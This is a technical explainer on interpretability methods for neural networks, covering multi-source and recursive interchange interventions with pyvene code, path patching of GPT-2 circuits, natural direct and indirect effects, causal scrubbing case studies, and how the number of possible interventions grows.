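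The first weakness can be severe, because a random 22-dimensional subspace of a 3,840-dimensional layer contains on average only about 0.6% of the squared length of the layer's state, and swapping so little usually has no effect. Juan and colleagues reduce the problem by drawing their random subspaces only from directions in which the layer's activity varies. Several such draws make a much fairer control than a single draw from the whole layer.

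When the sites are attention heads, other heads can serve as the control. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) tests a published account of how GPT-2 completes a sentence with one of two names, and compares the heads named in that account with random heads. It also includes a sham hypothesis for a different task, on which accuracy was at most 1%. The paper also shows why a high score needs a comparison. Swapping the heads that write the name into the output succeeded 98.5% to 99.5% of the time in all three versions of the model under study, so this test barely distinguished the versions. Swapping the heads that provide their input distinguished the versions better.

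### A joint swap in pyvene

In pyvene, a joint swap is a list of sites with the mode set to "parallel", which applies all the swaps to the same base run. (A serial mode handles swaps on the source runs themselves.) The library's standard example uses three prompts:

- Base: "The capital of Spain is"
- First source: "The language of Spain is"
- Second source: "The capital of Italy is"

A shortened version of the code, where `tok` converts a prompt into the model's input format, looks like this:

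```python
site = {"layer": 3, "component": "block_output"}
config = pv.IntervenableConfig([site, site], mode="parallel")
model = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

where = ([[[1]], [[3]]],   # positions to read in the sources
         [[[1]], [[3]]])   # positions to write in the base
original, swapped = model(base, [source_1, source_2],
                          {"sources->base": where})
```

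Here `base`, `source_1` and `source_2` are the three prompts tokenized with `tok`. Positions count from zero, so the code takes the state at "language" from the first source and the state at "Italy" from the second, and writes them over the states at "capital" and "Spain" in the base. According to *pyvene*, the model might then continue as if the prompt were about the language of Italy.

In the tutorial's printed output, GPT-2's most probable next words are "the" (7.2%), "a" (5.7%), "not" (4.4%) and "Italian" (3.4%). The example shows how to write the code, but it doesn't measure the effect of the joint swap, because Wu runs it on one set of prompts and doesn't compare it with single swaps. Copying "Italy" alone might also have made "Italian" more likely. The code also doesn't change the state of the final word, "is", which by the point of the swap has passed through four layers where it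 could pick up information from "capital" and "Spain".

The example would make a good test, though. The algorithm would have one variable for the relation (capital or language) and one for the country. The label for the joint swap is "Italian", while the correct answers to the three prompts are "Madrid", "Spanish" and "Rome", so a network couldn't pass by repeating any of those answers. The experimenter could compare the probabilities of only these four words, as Trinley and colleagues do with pronouns, ignoring words like "the" and "a", and then repeat the swap with many countries and relations.

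The controls need only small changes to the code. The first control uses the base input as both sources. The second uses one source for all the sites, which pyvene can group for this purpose. The third changes the layer, positions or subspaces in the list of sites.

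## Intervening on the source run itself

A recursive interchange intervention, unlike a joint swap, takes its state from a source run that already contains a swap. The experimenter can then change one variable, let a second respond, and pass on only that response.

Geiger and colleagues define these interventions by depth. An ordinary interchange intervention, with one source or several, has depth 0. At depth m + 1, each state comes from a source run that carries an intervention of depth m. In the notation of the previous section, their Definition 45 is:

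RecIntInvᵐ⁺¹(M, ⟨s₁, …, sₖ⟩, ⟨X₁, …, Xₖ⟩, ⟨i₁, …, iₖ⟩) = Proj(X₁, Solve(M, s₁ ∘ i₁)) ∪ … ∪ Proj(Xₖ, Solve(M, sₖ ∘ iₖ))

The new symbols i₁ to iₖ are the interventions on the source runs, and Solve(M, s₁ ∘ i₁) gives the values of all the variables when the model runs on s₁ with i₁ applied. Although i₁ to iₖ must all have the same depth, an experimenter can still combine altered sources with untouched ones, because an untouched source can count as having any depth. Overwriting a run with its own values changes nothing.

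### A worked example

Take an algorithm with inputs x1 and x2:

- a = x1
- c = x2
- b = a · c
- y = a + b, the output

The base is (1, 2) and the source is (3, 5).

| Run | a | c | b | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Source | 3 | 5 | 15 | 18 |
| Base, with a from the source | 3 | 2 | 6 | 9 |
| Base, with b from the source | 1 | 2 | 15 | 16 |
| Base, with b from the third row | 1 | 2 | 6 | 7 |

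The last row is a recursive intervention of depth 1. It takes three forward passes:

1. Run the model on (3, 5) and store a, which is 3.
2. Run the model on (1, 2), overwrite a with 3, and store b, which is now 6.
3. Run the model on (1, 2) again, leave a at 1, and overwrite b with 6. The output is 7.

To test a network, the experimenter makes the same three passes using the sites for a and b, with 7 as the counterfactual label. Each further level adds a pass, so an intervention of depth m with one site per level takes m + 2 passes. The second and third passes use the same input here, but the definition doesn't require this.

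Changing a from 1 to 3 raises the output from 3 to 9, an increase of 6. The nested swap shows that 4 of this goes through b. To find the rest, we set a to 3 and hold b at its base value of 2. This raises the output from 3 to 5, so a directly contributes 2. This second test is a joint swap in which the base is the source for b.

### When nesting is necessary

We could have gotten b = 6 without a nested swap. An ordinary run on (3, 2) has the same b, and a single-source swap from it also gives 7. This works because a and c depend on different inputs, so every combination of their values occurs on some input.

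Suppose instead that c copies x1, as a does. Then b is x1 squared, which is always a perfect square for whole-number inputs. If the base has x1 = 2 and we set a to 3, b becomes 3 · 2 = 6, which no whole-number input produces. Only a nested swap can put that value into a clean run, where it gives y = 2 + 6 = 8.

Large networks usually resemble this second case. If we swap the output of one attention head in a language model, the components after it receive one state from the source and everything else from the base. Generally, no prompt would produce that mixture. The nested swap then shows how a later component responds to that head alone, which a swap from an ordinary prompt can't do. But the network is now in a state that never occurred in training, so a test may fail because the state is unusual.

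### Serial mode in pyvene

Nested swaps in *pyvene* use serial mode. The library's example has the same three prompts as its joint swap, with "The capital of Spain is" as the base:

```python
config = pv.IntervenableConfig(
    [{"layer": 3, "component": "block_output"},
     {"layer": 10, "component": "block_output"}],
    mode="serial")
model = pv.IntervenableModel(config, model=gpt2)

# sources: "The language of Spain is", "The capital of Italy is"
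original, swapped = model(
    base, [language_spain, capital_italy],
    {"source_0->source_1": 1,   # first source into second
     "source_1->base": 4})      # second source into base
```

The first swap takes the state at "language" after layer 3 and writes it over "capital" in the prompt about Italy. If this works, the run on that prompt is now about the language of Italy. The second swap takes the altered run's state at "is" after layer 10 and writes it into the base. "Italian" is then among the five most probable next words. Stanford NLP's reference page for *IntervenableConfig* gives "parallel" as the default mode, so the experimenter has to request serial mode.

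GPT-2 small has 12 layers, numbered from 0, so only one layer follows the second swap. Nearly all of the computation therefore happens in the altered source run, and the base has little opportunity to affect the answer. I would add a control that leaves out the first swap and copies the activation at "is" from an untouched run on "The capital of Italy is". If "Italian" still made the top five, the first swap would explain little of the result.

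### Direct and indirect effects

Splitting the total change into 4 and 2 is an idea from mediation analysis, a branch of causal inference that separates the routes by which a cause has its effect. In *Direct and Indirect Effects*, Judea Pearl gives the example of a drug that treats a disease but causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin may also affect the disease.

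We can measure the drug's direct effect by fixing everyone's aspirin dose. But no fixed dose isolates the indirect effect, because the drug would still act directly. Pearl's solution is to withhold the drug and give each patient as much aspirin as they would have taken with it. This is a nested counterfactual, since it puts the result of one hypothetical situation into another. In the worked example, a stays at 1 while b takes the value it would have if a were 3:

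- Total effect: y(a = 3) − y(a = 1) = 9 − 3 = 6
- Natural direct effect: y(a = 3, b as if a were 1) − y(a = 1) = 5 − 3 = 2
- Natural indirect effect: y(a = 1, b as if a were 3) − y(a = 1) = 7 − 3 = 4

"Natural" distinguishes these from the controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter chooses the value of b.

Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. *On relation between separable indirect effect, natural indirect effect* (2025) calls quantities that combine the two conditions "cross-world" and points out that real-world experiments can't observe them. Statisticians therefore need extra assumptions to estimate them. In a neural network, we can compute them directly because we can run the network on the same input as often as we like.

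The two effects add up to the total here because y is a sum. If y were a · b, the base would give 2 and the run with a set to 3 would give 18, a change of 16. Changing only a, with b held at 2, gives 6, and changing only b also gives 6. The direct and indirect effects are therefore 4 each, and the remaining 8 of the total change appears only when both a and b change.

In more extreme cases, both effects can be zero. Pearl describes a patient who takes aspirin only when treated, and for whom the treatment works only with aspirin. The natural direct effect is zero because the treatment does nothing without aspirin, which the patient doesn't take when untreated. If aspirin alone doesn't help either, the indirect effect is also zero, even though the treatment cures the patient. By contrast, the output of the chain network from earlier flips when either site disagrees with the leftover copy, so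 each route alone produces the entire effect. Testing one route at a time can therefore understate or overstate how much the routes matter.

The size of an effect also depends on which run we start from. Pearl starts from the unchanged run and measures how far the output moves. Geiger and colleagues start from the changed run and measure how far the output falls when they restore one part. For y = a · b, restoring either part takes the output from 18 to 6, so both effects are 12 instead of 4. Two studies of the same connection can therefore report very different numbers even if they agree about how the network works. Pearl proves that the total effect always equals a direct effect measured from one run plus an indirect effect measured from the other, which here is 4 + 12 = 16. The 2025 paper also measures its two effects from different runs, so they always sum to the total.

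### Path patching

Most nested swaps in interpretability research go by the name of path patching. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, introduced it to measure the influence of one component on another along a chosen connection. It involves three kinds of site:

- The sender takes its state from a source input.
- The receiver responds to the sender, and the experimenter passes on only this response.
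- Frozen sites keep their base values, so the sender can't influence the receiver through them.

Geiger and colleagues write it as a recursive intervention of depth 1, in two steps. H is the set of senders, F the set of frozen sites, and R₁ to Rₖ are the receivers:

i_R = IntInv(M, ⟨s, base⟩, ⟨H, F \ {R}⟩), for each receiver R

j = RecIntInv(M, ⟨base, …, base⟩, ⟨R₁, …, Rₖ⟩, ⟨i_R₁, …, i_Rₖ⟩)

The first step is a joint swap with two sources, since the senders get their states from s and the frozen sites get theirs from the base. It doesn't freeze the receivers in R, because they couldn't respond if it did. The second step reads each receiver's state from its own altered run and collects these states into j. The experimenter then runs the network on the base with the receivers set to their states in j and measures the output.

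In the worked example, a is the sender and b is the receiver, and there is nothing to freeze. Suppose we add a variable d = 2a and change b to a · c + d, so that b is 4 on the base (1, 2). Setting a to 3 raises b to 12, but if we freeze d at its base value of 2, b rises only to 8 because a can no longer affect it through d.

Whether a connection counts as direct depends on which components are frozen. Wang and colleagues freeze every attention head except the sender but recompute the MLPs, the layers that process each word separately. Their "direct" effect of one head on another therefore includes influence that passes through MLPs. *Localizing Circuits for Deductive Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models* (2026) follows Wang and colleagues, but its formula conditions only on the sender's state and freezes nothing. Read literally, the formula also includes influence that passes through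 any heads in between.

### Tracing a circuit backwards

Wang and colleagues used path patching to explain how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The correct answer is "Mary", and the model scores the correct name above the wrong one on 99.3% of such sentences. Each source used the same sentence pattern with three unrelated names. They measured how much each patch changed the average margin between the two names' scores, which is 3.56 without patching.

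They started at the output and worked backwards, using the heads they found at each step to choose the receivers for the next. An attention head has three inputs that can serve as receivers. The query and the keys determine which words the head attends to, and the values determine what it copies from them.

1. **Receiver: the final state, from which the model computes its output.** Patching three heads greatly reduced the margin. These heads attend mostly to the right name and copy it, so Wang and colleagues called them Name Movers. Two other heads had the opposite effect and pushed against the right answer.
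2. **Receiver: the queries of the Name Movers.** Four heads mattered here. When the researchers patched all four, the Name Movers paid more attention to the first "John". Normally, then, these four heads steer them away from the repeated name.
3. **Receiver: the values of those four heads.** This led to four more heads, which detect that "John" has occurred before. Two attend from the second "John" to the first, and two attend to the word just after the first.
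4. **Receiver: the keys of the last two heads.** Two earlier heads supply them with information about the preceding word.

Together these steps suggest that the model finds the name that occurs twice, stops attending to it, and copies the other one. The full circuit has 26 heads. When the researchers replaced the output of every head outside the circuit with an average, the model kept 87% of its margin.

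Under this explanation, the model relies on repetition to rule out a name, so mentioning Mary a second time should cause more errors. Adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" raised the error rate from 0.7% to 23.4%, while an extra sentence about John lowered it to 0.4%. Wang and colleagues concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

Path patching initially missed an important part of the mechanism. When the researchers disabled all three Name Movers, the margin fell by only 5% because other heads took over their role. They repeated path patching with the Name Movers disabled and identified eight of these backup heads. The original search was unlikely to find them because it changed one connection while everything else worked normally, and the backup heads do little when the Name Movers are working.

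Even the 26-head circuit is incomplete. Wang and colleagues searched for groups of its heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the whole model differently. After removing the worst group they found, the circuit's margin and the model's margin differed by 3.09, which is 87% of the original margin.

### Testing a whole set of paths

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extended the method to any set of paths from input to output. They rewrite the network so that each path has its own copy of the input. In the worked example, x1 reaches the output by two paths and x2 by one, so the rewritten function is:

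y = p + q · r

Here p and q are copies of x1, and r is a copy of x2. With all copies at their base values, y is 1 + 1 · 2 = 3. Changing only q to 3 gives 7, the result of the nested swap, and changing only p to 3 gives 5. The copies have the same effect as the nesting. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note that the result is a deterministic version of what Pearl calls a path-specific effect.

A hypothesis in their framework is a list of the paths that matter. To test it, they feed a different input to all the *other* paths and check that the output stays the same. The score is:

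proportion explained = 1 − (average change from patching the unimportant paths / average change from patching all paths)

Suppose the other input is (3, 2) and the hypothesis is that only the paths through b matter. Patching the direct path changes y by 2, and patching everything changes it by 6, so the hypothesis explains 67% of the change. The hypothesis that only the direct path matters explains 33%.

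This reverses the swap tests described so far, which change a site that matters and predict a new output. It also needs no high-level model, so a high score is evidence of where information flows but doesn't show what the network computes with it. Causal scrubbing, which applies the recursion to every part of a hypothesis, allows more specific claims about what each part represents.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues applied their test to induction, the tendency of language models to continue a repeated pattern. For example, after "Nathan and Mary went to the store. N", GPT-2 assigns a high probability to "athan" as the next token. In the standard explanation, an early head marks each token with the one before it. A later "induction head" then attends to a position marked with the current token and copies the token there.

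They tested this on a small transformer with two attention layers and no MLPs. On their scale, 0% means that a hypothesis does no better than ignoring the induction heads. They split the standard explanation into separate claims about the induction heads' queries, keys and values. These claims scored between 48.7% and 64.1% when tested separately, but only 28.2% when tested together. The joint test is harder because it patches every path that is unimportant according to any of the claims.

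They then added paths in three rounds:

| Paths added | Proportion explained |
|---|---|
| None (the standard explanation) | 28.2% |
| Paths from the same words through other first-layer heads | 48.6% |
| Paths from several recent words instead of one | 55.2% |
| Paths that let one head repeat words regardless of context | 73.5% |

The last round came from looking at individual words where the patched model did badly. One of the two induction heads also seemed to raise the probability of words that had occurred before, whether or not the pattern around them repeated. The standard explanation left out most of what these heads were doing, though it wasn't wrong.

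The choice of source input determines which information such a test can detect. In a second experiment, GPT-2 small continued prompts like "The organization estimates that 50-", usually with another number. For one head, replacing the prompt's number with random noise lowered the probability of a numerical continuation from 88.1% to 82.5%, while patching in a different number left it at 88.0%. The head may help the model recognize that the word is a number without carrying which number it is, and a source that also contains a number can't reveal that role.

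Even a perfect score doesn't mean the list of paths is complete. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues give the example of an output decided by a majority vote among identical components. Any set of paths that includes a majority of the components scores 100%, whatever the others do.

### Path patching in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still use path patching much as Wang and colleagues did, but they now automate more of the search. *APP* (2025) presents a faster version of the method. Its search procedure takes a receiver, scores every head in earlier layers as a possible sender, and makes the best ones the next receivers. Heads further from the receiver have to pass a stricter threshold, which keeps weak candidates out of the circuit but presumably also makes the search more likely to miss real long-range connections.

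Two studies from 2026 apply the method to entity tracking, in which a model must track changes to the people or things in a text. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026) patches the value and query inputs of receiver heads separately, to distinguish senders that supply information from senders that direct a head's attention. In Gemma-9B, 38 of the 672 attention heads were enough to recover most of the behaviour. One group of heads that is active in some models is absent from the Gemma circuit. The paper suggests that other heads may carry its information, or that the information may already be available where it is needed.

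Computation remains a constraint on larger models. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) used Gemma-2-2B to check whether its findings generalize, because patching Llama-3.1-70B takes so much computation. It looked for one circuit that handles descriptions of where objects are and another that handles the operation of putting an object somewhere. The initial 33 heads in the circuit for the operation didn't reproduce the model's behaviour well enough, so the researchers added eight more to reach 90% of the model's accuracy. The circuit for descriptions did better than the whole model, which suggests that some of the heads left out of it normally suppress the right answer.

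## Causal scrubbing: resampling every part of a hypothesis at once

Causal scrubbing replaces almost every state in the network at once and checks whether the network still performs its task, whereas path patching tests one connection, or one set of connections, at a time. Researchers at Redwood Research, a nonprofit AI safety lab, introduced the method in *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) because they wanted a test that would give a whole explanation a single score.

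If a site carries only the value of one high-level variable, we should be able to replace its state with the state from any other input that gives the variable the same value. If a part of the network is irrelevant, we should be able to replace its state with the state from any input. Causal scrubbing makes all these replacements together and then measures the network's loss, a measure of how wrong its predictions are. If the hypothesis is right, the loss should barely change.

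A hypothesis consists of the network written as a graph of computations, a high-level model, and a map from each high-level variable to a site. Unlike the alignments used so far, the map includes no rule for reading a site's state as a high-level value. To run the test, we only need to know which inputs give a variable the same value.

### The recursion on three variables

In Redwood's main example, the input is three numbers, and the right answer is True if the first or the second is greater than 3. The hypothesis has three variables:

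- A records whether the first number is greater than 3.
- B records whether the second number is greater than 3.
- D records whether A or B is True, and determines the answer.

The network has a fourth part, C, which also feeds into D's site but is irrelevant according to the hypothesis. The sites for A and B can read all three numbers. The algorithm works back from the output:

1. Draw a reference input, say (5, 6, 7). Its label is True.
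2. D is True on the reference, so draw a random input on which D is also True, say (8, 0, 4).
3. On (8, 0, 4), A is True and B is False. Draw a random input on which A is True, say (4, 1, 9), and another on which B is False, say (7, 2, 6). For C, draw any input, say (1, 9, 3).
4. A depends only on the first number, so keep the 4 from (4, 1, 9) and take the other two numbers from a random input. The site for A might then run on (4, 5, 0). In the same way, the site for B keeps the 2 and might run on (0, 2, 3).
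5. Compute the three states, feed them into D's site, and compare the network's answer with the label from step 1.

No part of the network runs on the reference input, which supplies only the label. If the hypothesis is right, the network still answers True. The algorithm repeats this for many reference inputs and averages the loss.

Now suppose B's site actually records whether the second number is greater than 3 *and the first is not*. The network still answers every ordinary input correctly, because A covers the remaining cases. In a scrubbed run, however, the first number that B's site reads is random. If all numbers from 0 to 9 are equally likely, D depends on B's signal in 24% of runs, and the random first number suppresses that signal in 60% of those, so the network gets 14.4% of scrubbed runs wrong.

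Redwood's version uses the same random input for all the irrelevant parts that feed into one site. Otherwise the score would depend on whether the researcher had treated a layer of attention heads as one part or as several. The version in Geiger and colleagues' 2025 article samples a new input for each irrelevant connection, so the two versions can give different scores for the same hypothesis.

### Why the network becomes a tree

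Suppose an early attention head feeds into both A's site and B's site. The recursion reaches this head twice, once from A and once from B, and draws a different input each time, so the head must have two states in the same run.

Redwood handles this by unrolling the network into a tree, in which each part has a separate copy for every path from it to the output. The path-patching framework described earlier uses the same technique. The software can compute the shared head once for each path instead of building the tree.

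Nested swaps can give the early head two different states, which a single joint swap can't do. We can take A's state from a run in which the early head has its state from one source, and B's state from a run in which the head has its state from another. Geiger and colleagues therefore write causal scrubbing as a recursive interchange intervention on every connection in the network.

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. If a hypothesis has five layers of ten parts, and each part feeds into every part of the next layer, there are 100,000 paths from input to output.

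### Case study: balanced parentheses

Redwood first applied the method to a three-layer transformer with two attention heads per layer. The model classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99% accuracy and a loss of 0.0003. The researchers had already worked out a likely explanation: three heads pass the important information to the output. Two of them check that the string starts with "(" and has as many opening as closing parentheses. The third checks that the nesting depth never goes negative.

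They scored each version of the hypothesis like this:

loss recovered = (random loss − scrubbed loss) / (random loss − original loss)

The random loss, 4.30, is what the network gets when its answers are shuffled among the strings.

| Hypothesis | Scrubbed loss | Loss recovered | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three heads make the two checks | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus how the two counting heads get their information | 0.53 | 88% | 87% |
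| The same as the first, plus how the depth head gets its information | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
| All of these claims together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

More specific hypotheses allow more replacements, so they are harder to satisfy. Testing the last hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in a single run, 42 of which go to the depth head, one for each position in the string. That head marks the string as unbalanced if any position looks wrong, so a small inaccuracy at one position can spoil the whole run.

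A model that ignored the string could recover more than 72%. Only 26% of the strings are balanced, so always giving "balanced" a probability of 26% would result in a loss of about 0.57, or 87% recovered on this scale. The scrubbed network does worse because it is very confident, so its mistakes add a lot to the loss. Its accuracy of 82% is only slightly better than the 74% from always answering "unbalanced".

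### Case study: induction

The second study examined induction heads in a transformer with two attention layers, eight heads per layer and no MLPs. The researchers chose text ending in tokens after which induction is often useful. The model's loss on this text was 0.160. Replacing the states of its two induction heads with states from unrelated text raised the loss to 0.213. A hypothesis's score is the share of this 0.053 increase that it recovers.

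The standard explanation's claims about queries, keys and values recovered 51%, 79% and 90% separately, but only 35% together. The researchers then revised the hypothesis four times:

| Information the induction heads may use | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Standard explanation | 35% |
| Also the average effect of the other first-layer heads | 62% |
| Also the last three tokens, for queries and keys | 76% |
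| Also the full output of four first-layer heads, for queries and keys | 91% |
| As in the 76% version, but with three heads in the queries simplified to attend only to the current token | 86% |

They preferred the last version to the one that scored 91%, because it makes a more specific claim about what the first layer does.

This study tests less than the parentheses study does. As *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* explains, the high-level model is the network with the irrelevant connections removed, and each variable stands for everything in its site. No two different states count as equivalent, so the researchers replaced only the irrelevant information, using one other text for each example. The 86% is therefore evidence about which routes the information takes, much like a path patching result, but not about what the states mean.

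Variengien, who helped find the 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small, later scrubbed it. The result was worse than the 87% from the original test, which used averages. Variengien suggests two reasons: states from other inputs are more disruptive than averages, and scrubbing selects paths instead of whole heads. In the original test, one head in the circuit could still receive correct information from another along a route the explanation didn't mention.

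### Comparison with multi-source swaps

| | Multi-source swap | Causal scrubbing |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed sources | Any inputs, including ones that change a variable's value | Only inputs that keep the variable's value the same |
| Leftover state | Keeps its base values | Comes from random inputs |
| Expected result | The counterfactual label | Unchanged performance |
| Use of the high-level model | Predicts the network's output | Only selects the sources |
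| Shared parts | One state per run | Can have a different state on each path |
| Usual score | Share of swaps with the right output | Average loss |

The most important difference, shown in the fourth row, is that scrubbing, unlike a swap test, never intervenes on the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues conclude that it establishes no correspondence between interventions on the algorithm and on the network, and they class it as a form of ablation.

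The two methods can still reveal the same flaw. The earlier AND network with a leftover copy had an IIA of 87.5% on joint swaps, which change the two aligned sites and keep the copy. Scrubbing keeps the values in the aligned sites and randomizes the leftover copy. This produces the same 16 combinations of values at the same frequencies, so the network is again right 87.5% of the time.

Scrubbing accepts some hypotheses that swaps reject. Suppose a network adds two numbers, storing the first in site P and the second in site Q. A false hypothesis is that each site stores *both* numbers, and that the network adds the first number stored in Q to the second number stored in P. This hypothesis predicts the right sum on every ordinary input. But if we copy P from a run on (4, 6) into a run on (1, 2), it predicts 1 + 6 = 7, while the network outputs 4 + 2 = 6, so the swap reveals the error. Scrubbing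 misses it because only the original input gives either variable the same value. Every replacement therefore leaves the state unchanged, and the hypothesis gets a perfect score.

The reverse can happen because of the tree. Suppose each input is a True/False value written in one of three colours, and the colour should not matter. In the algorithm, Y1 copies the value, Y2 copies Y1, and the output is Y1 AND Y2. In the network, site 1 stores the value and its colour. Site 2 copies both from site 1 and separately stores the colour it reads directly from the input. The network gives the correct output unless the three stored colours are all different, when it flips its answer.

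No joint swap on the two sites produces three different colours. If we overwrite site 2, both of its colours come from the same source. If we overwrite only site 1, site 2 copies the new colour from it. The interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100%. Scrubbing draws all three colours independently, so they all differ in two ninths of runs (22%), and the network gets those runs wrong. A nested swap can also find the problem, by taking site 2's state from a run in which site 1 has already changed. No real input has three different colours, though, so the failure may not matter.

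### Objections and replies

A high score doesn't show that every part named in the hypothesis is necessary. At the extreme, if the hypothesis is that everything matters, no replacements are allowed and the score is 100% of the loss recovered. Redwood Research addresses this by starting with a broad hypothesis and making it more specific while watching the score. This only helps if researchers report both the score and how specific their hypothesis is.

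Scrubbing also can't distinguish two features that always occur together in the data, and confusing two highly correlated features lowers the score only slightly. In the parentheses study, a hypothesis that left out the check for an initial "(" still recovered 88%, compared with 93% with the check included. The researchers could not have told from the 88% alone that a check was missing. Redwood's researchers acknowledged this objection in their original post, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a survey of interpretability methods, repeats it.

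A more serious problem is that errors can cancel in the average. For example, some heads lower the score of the right answer. A hypothesis that omits them scrubs away their harmful effect, and the improvement can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits something useful. Splitting up noise can hide omissions in the same way. If two equal parts of a noise term always move together in the network, drawing them from separate inputs halves the variance of their sum, and the scrubbed network can do better than the real one.

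The error can be large, as in a game where a model must guess a random-looking bit. Half the rounds are easy and half are hard. In easy rounds, a right guess earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right guess earns 10 and a wrong one loses 20. Answering "I don't know" always scores 0. A model that can't compute the bit guesses in easy rounds and says "I don't know" in hard ones, for an average of 0.25 points per round.

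Suppose the hypothesis is that the model guesses in easy rounds but gives the correct answer in hard ones. For a hard round whose answer is 1, scrubbing can substitute an easy round in which the model guessed 1. Half the substitutes are easy rounds like this, and each earns 10 points. The scrubbed model averages about 2.6 points, ten times the real model's score, even though the hypothesis is false.

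Redwood proposes letting an adversary add details to the hypothesis and checking whether the score changes. Here the adversary would add a variable for the difficulty of the round. Hard rounds could then replace only other hard rounds, and the false gain would disappear. However, the researchers had no general way to combine two hypotheses that divide the network differently.

The algorithm also requires inputs to match exactly on a variable's value. If the variable is continuous, there may be no other input that matches, even though one with a very close value would make a reasonable test. Redwood experimented with a generalized version that allows approximate matches, but had not settled how it should work.

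A few months after Redwood Research's post appeared, Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, raised a more basic doubt about the scores. He commented on the post that he regretted having thought he knew how to interpret them, adding, "actually I'm pretty confused about this". It was unclear whether a score of 50% meant that an explanation was mostly right or basically wrong. In a later review, he wrote that the project's main contribution was negative results about interpretability, which led Redwood to stop working on it. A reply to that review pointed to successes on toy models, including networks trained on modular arithmetic.

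### Use in 2025 and 2026

The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) names causal scrubbing and interchange interventions as two popular ways to check whether a circuit causes a behaviour. According to *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision* (2026), causal scrubbing made replacing a state with one from another input a common alternative to replacing it with an average.

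Even networks designed to be easy to interpret have trouble passing the full test. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), from OpenAI, describes small models trained on Python code in which most weights are zero, so that each task depends on few parts. On some tasks but not others, its circuits meet the requirement that equivalent states be interchangeable. In early experiments, replacing the irrelevant parts with random states disrupted the circuits much more than replacing them with averages, and the researchers used averages instead. They also removed each circuit from the full model and confirmed that performance collapsed, a test of necessity that scrubbing doesn't include.

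They defend averages by arguing that an unusual state should hurt performance much more often than it helps, so the test is unlikely to make a circuit look better than it is. But there are exceptions. Suppose a network normally relies on one part but switches to a backup when that part's state is near zero. If the part's average is zero, replacing its state with the average activates the backup, and the part looks irrelevant. A random state from another input doesn't activate the backup, so performance drops, which shows that the network was using the part.

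## Counting the possible interventions and choosing which to run

A joint swap on k variables needs a base input and k source inputs. With n possible inputs, there are n choices for each of these, so there are n^(k+1) swaps, and every extra source multiplies the number by n. Hierarchical equality with three shapes has 3⁴ = 81 inputs, and Geiger and colleagues count the swaps on Y1 and Y2 like this:

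| Variables overwritten | Formula | Number |
|---|---|---|
| None | n | 81 |
| Y1 only | n² | 6,561 |
| Y2 only | n² | 6,561 |
| Both | n³ | 531,441 |

Together these make 544,644. For m variables, the total is n(1 + n)^m, because each variable either keeps its base state or takes a state from one of n sources.

Collecting and storing the states from every source takes 81 runs, after which each two-source swap takes one run instead of three. The number of possible swaps still grows just as fast. In the 2020 study of BERT, pairing 2,678 examples gave about 7 million single-source swaps, and the same examples allow 19 billion two-source swaps. At 1,000 runs per second, the single-source swaps would take two hours and the two-source swaps seven months.

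### Nested swaps and their duplicates

With one level of nesting, the source run can be any of the n(1 + n)^m runs just counted. Each variable then has 1 + n(1 + n)^m options, and the number of interventions is at most

n(1 + n(1 + n)^m)^m

For hierarchical equality this is 81 × 544,645², or about 2.4 × 10¹³. Nearly all of these are duplicates, for three reasons:

- Copying a state from the base into itself changes nothing. Leaving a variable alone is therefore the same as using the base as its source, and the 531,441 two-source swaps already include all the smaller ones.
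- If we overwrite a site in the source run and then read that same site, we get back the state we wrote. A direct swap would do the same.
- Changing one site in the source run has no effect on a site that doesn't depend on it. Y1 and Y2 don't depend on each other, so nesting adds nothing here, and the 24 trillion interventions reduce to 531,441.

Nesting does add new interventions if site B lies downstream of site A. We can choose the base, the source for A, the source for B, and the input that supplies A's state inside B's source run. That gives n⁴ different interventions, or about 43 million with 81 inputs. The exponent is the number of routes from input to output: one bypasses both sites, one goes through A only, one through B only, and one through A and then B. Each route can carry a different input. With m sites in sequence there are 2^m routes, so even with unlimited nesting there are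 at most n^(2^m) different interventions. For three sites and 81 inputs, that is about 1.9 × 10¹⁵.

Joint swaps are redundant in the hand-built network. Each site depends only on its own pair of shapes, so the 531,441 two-source swaps produce only 81 different hidden-layer states. This may not hold in a trained network, where the site for Y1 may also depend slightly on the second pair.

### Many inputs, few values

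The algorithm distinguishes far fewer cases than the network does. Y1 and Y2 have four joint settings, and a two-source swap pairs one of these in the base with one from the sources, so the half-million swaps fall into only 16 distinct cases under the algorithm.

The hypothesis implies that all states with the same value are interchangeable, and we can only test this by repeating each case with different inputs. But we usually learn less from the thousandth repetition of one case than from the first test of another.

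The number of cases also grows exponentially, though from a smaller base. Ten True/False variables have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 joint settings, and about a million combinations of base and source values. Garrido Mejia, Kirschbaum and colleagues (2024) point out in *Estimating Joint Interventional Distributions from Marginal Interventional Data* that the number of results from single-variable experiments grows much more slowly. Such experiments give two results per True/False variable, so only 20 for these ten.

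The counts so far assume that we have already chosen the sites, but there are also many possible alignments to choose from. In their 2023 paper on finding alignments, Geiger and colleagues consider a layer of 32 neurons, which has about 600 million possible sites of 16 neurons. They estimate that trying them all would take 6 × 10⁸ seconds, or 19 years. Each candidate alignment needs its own set of swaps, so the total number of swaps is the number of alignments multiplied by the number of swaps for each.

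### Swaps that do nothing and still pass

We usually can't run every swap, so we have to choose. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which swaps to evaluate.

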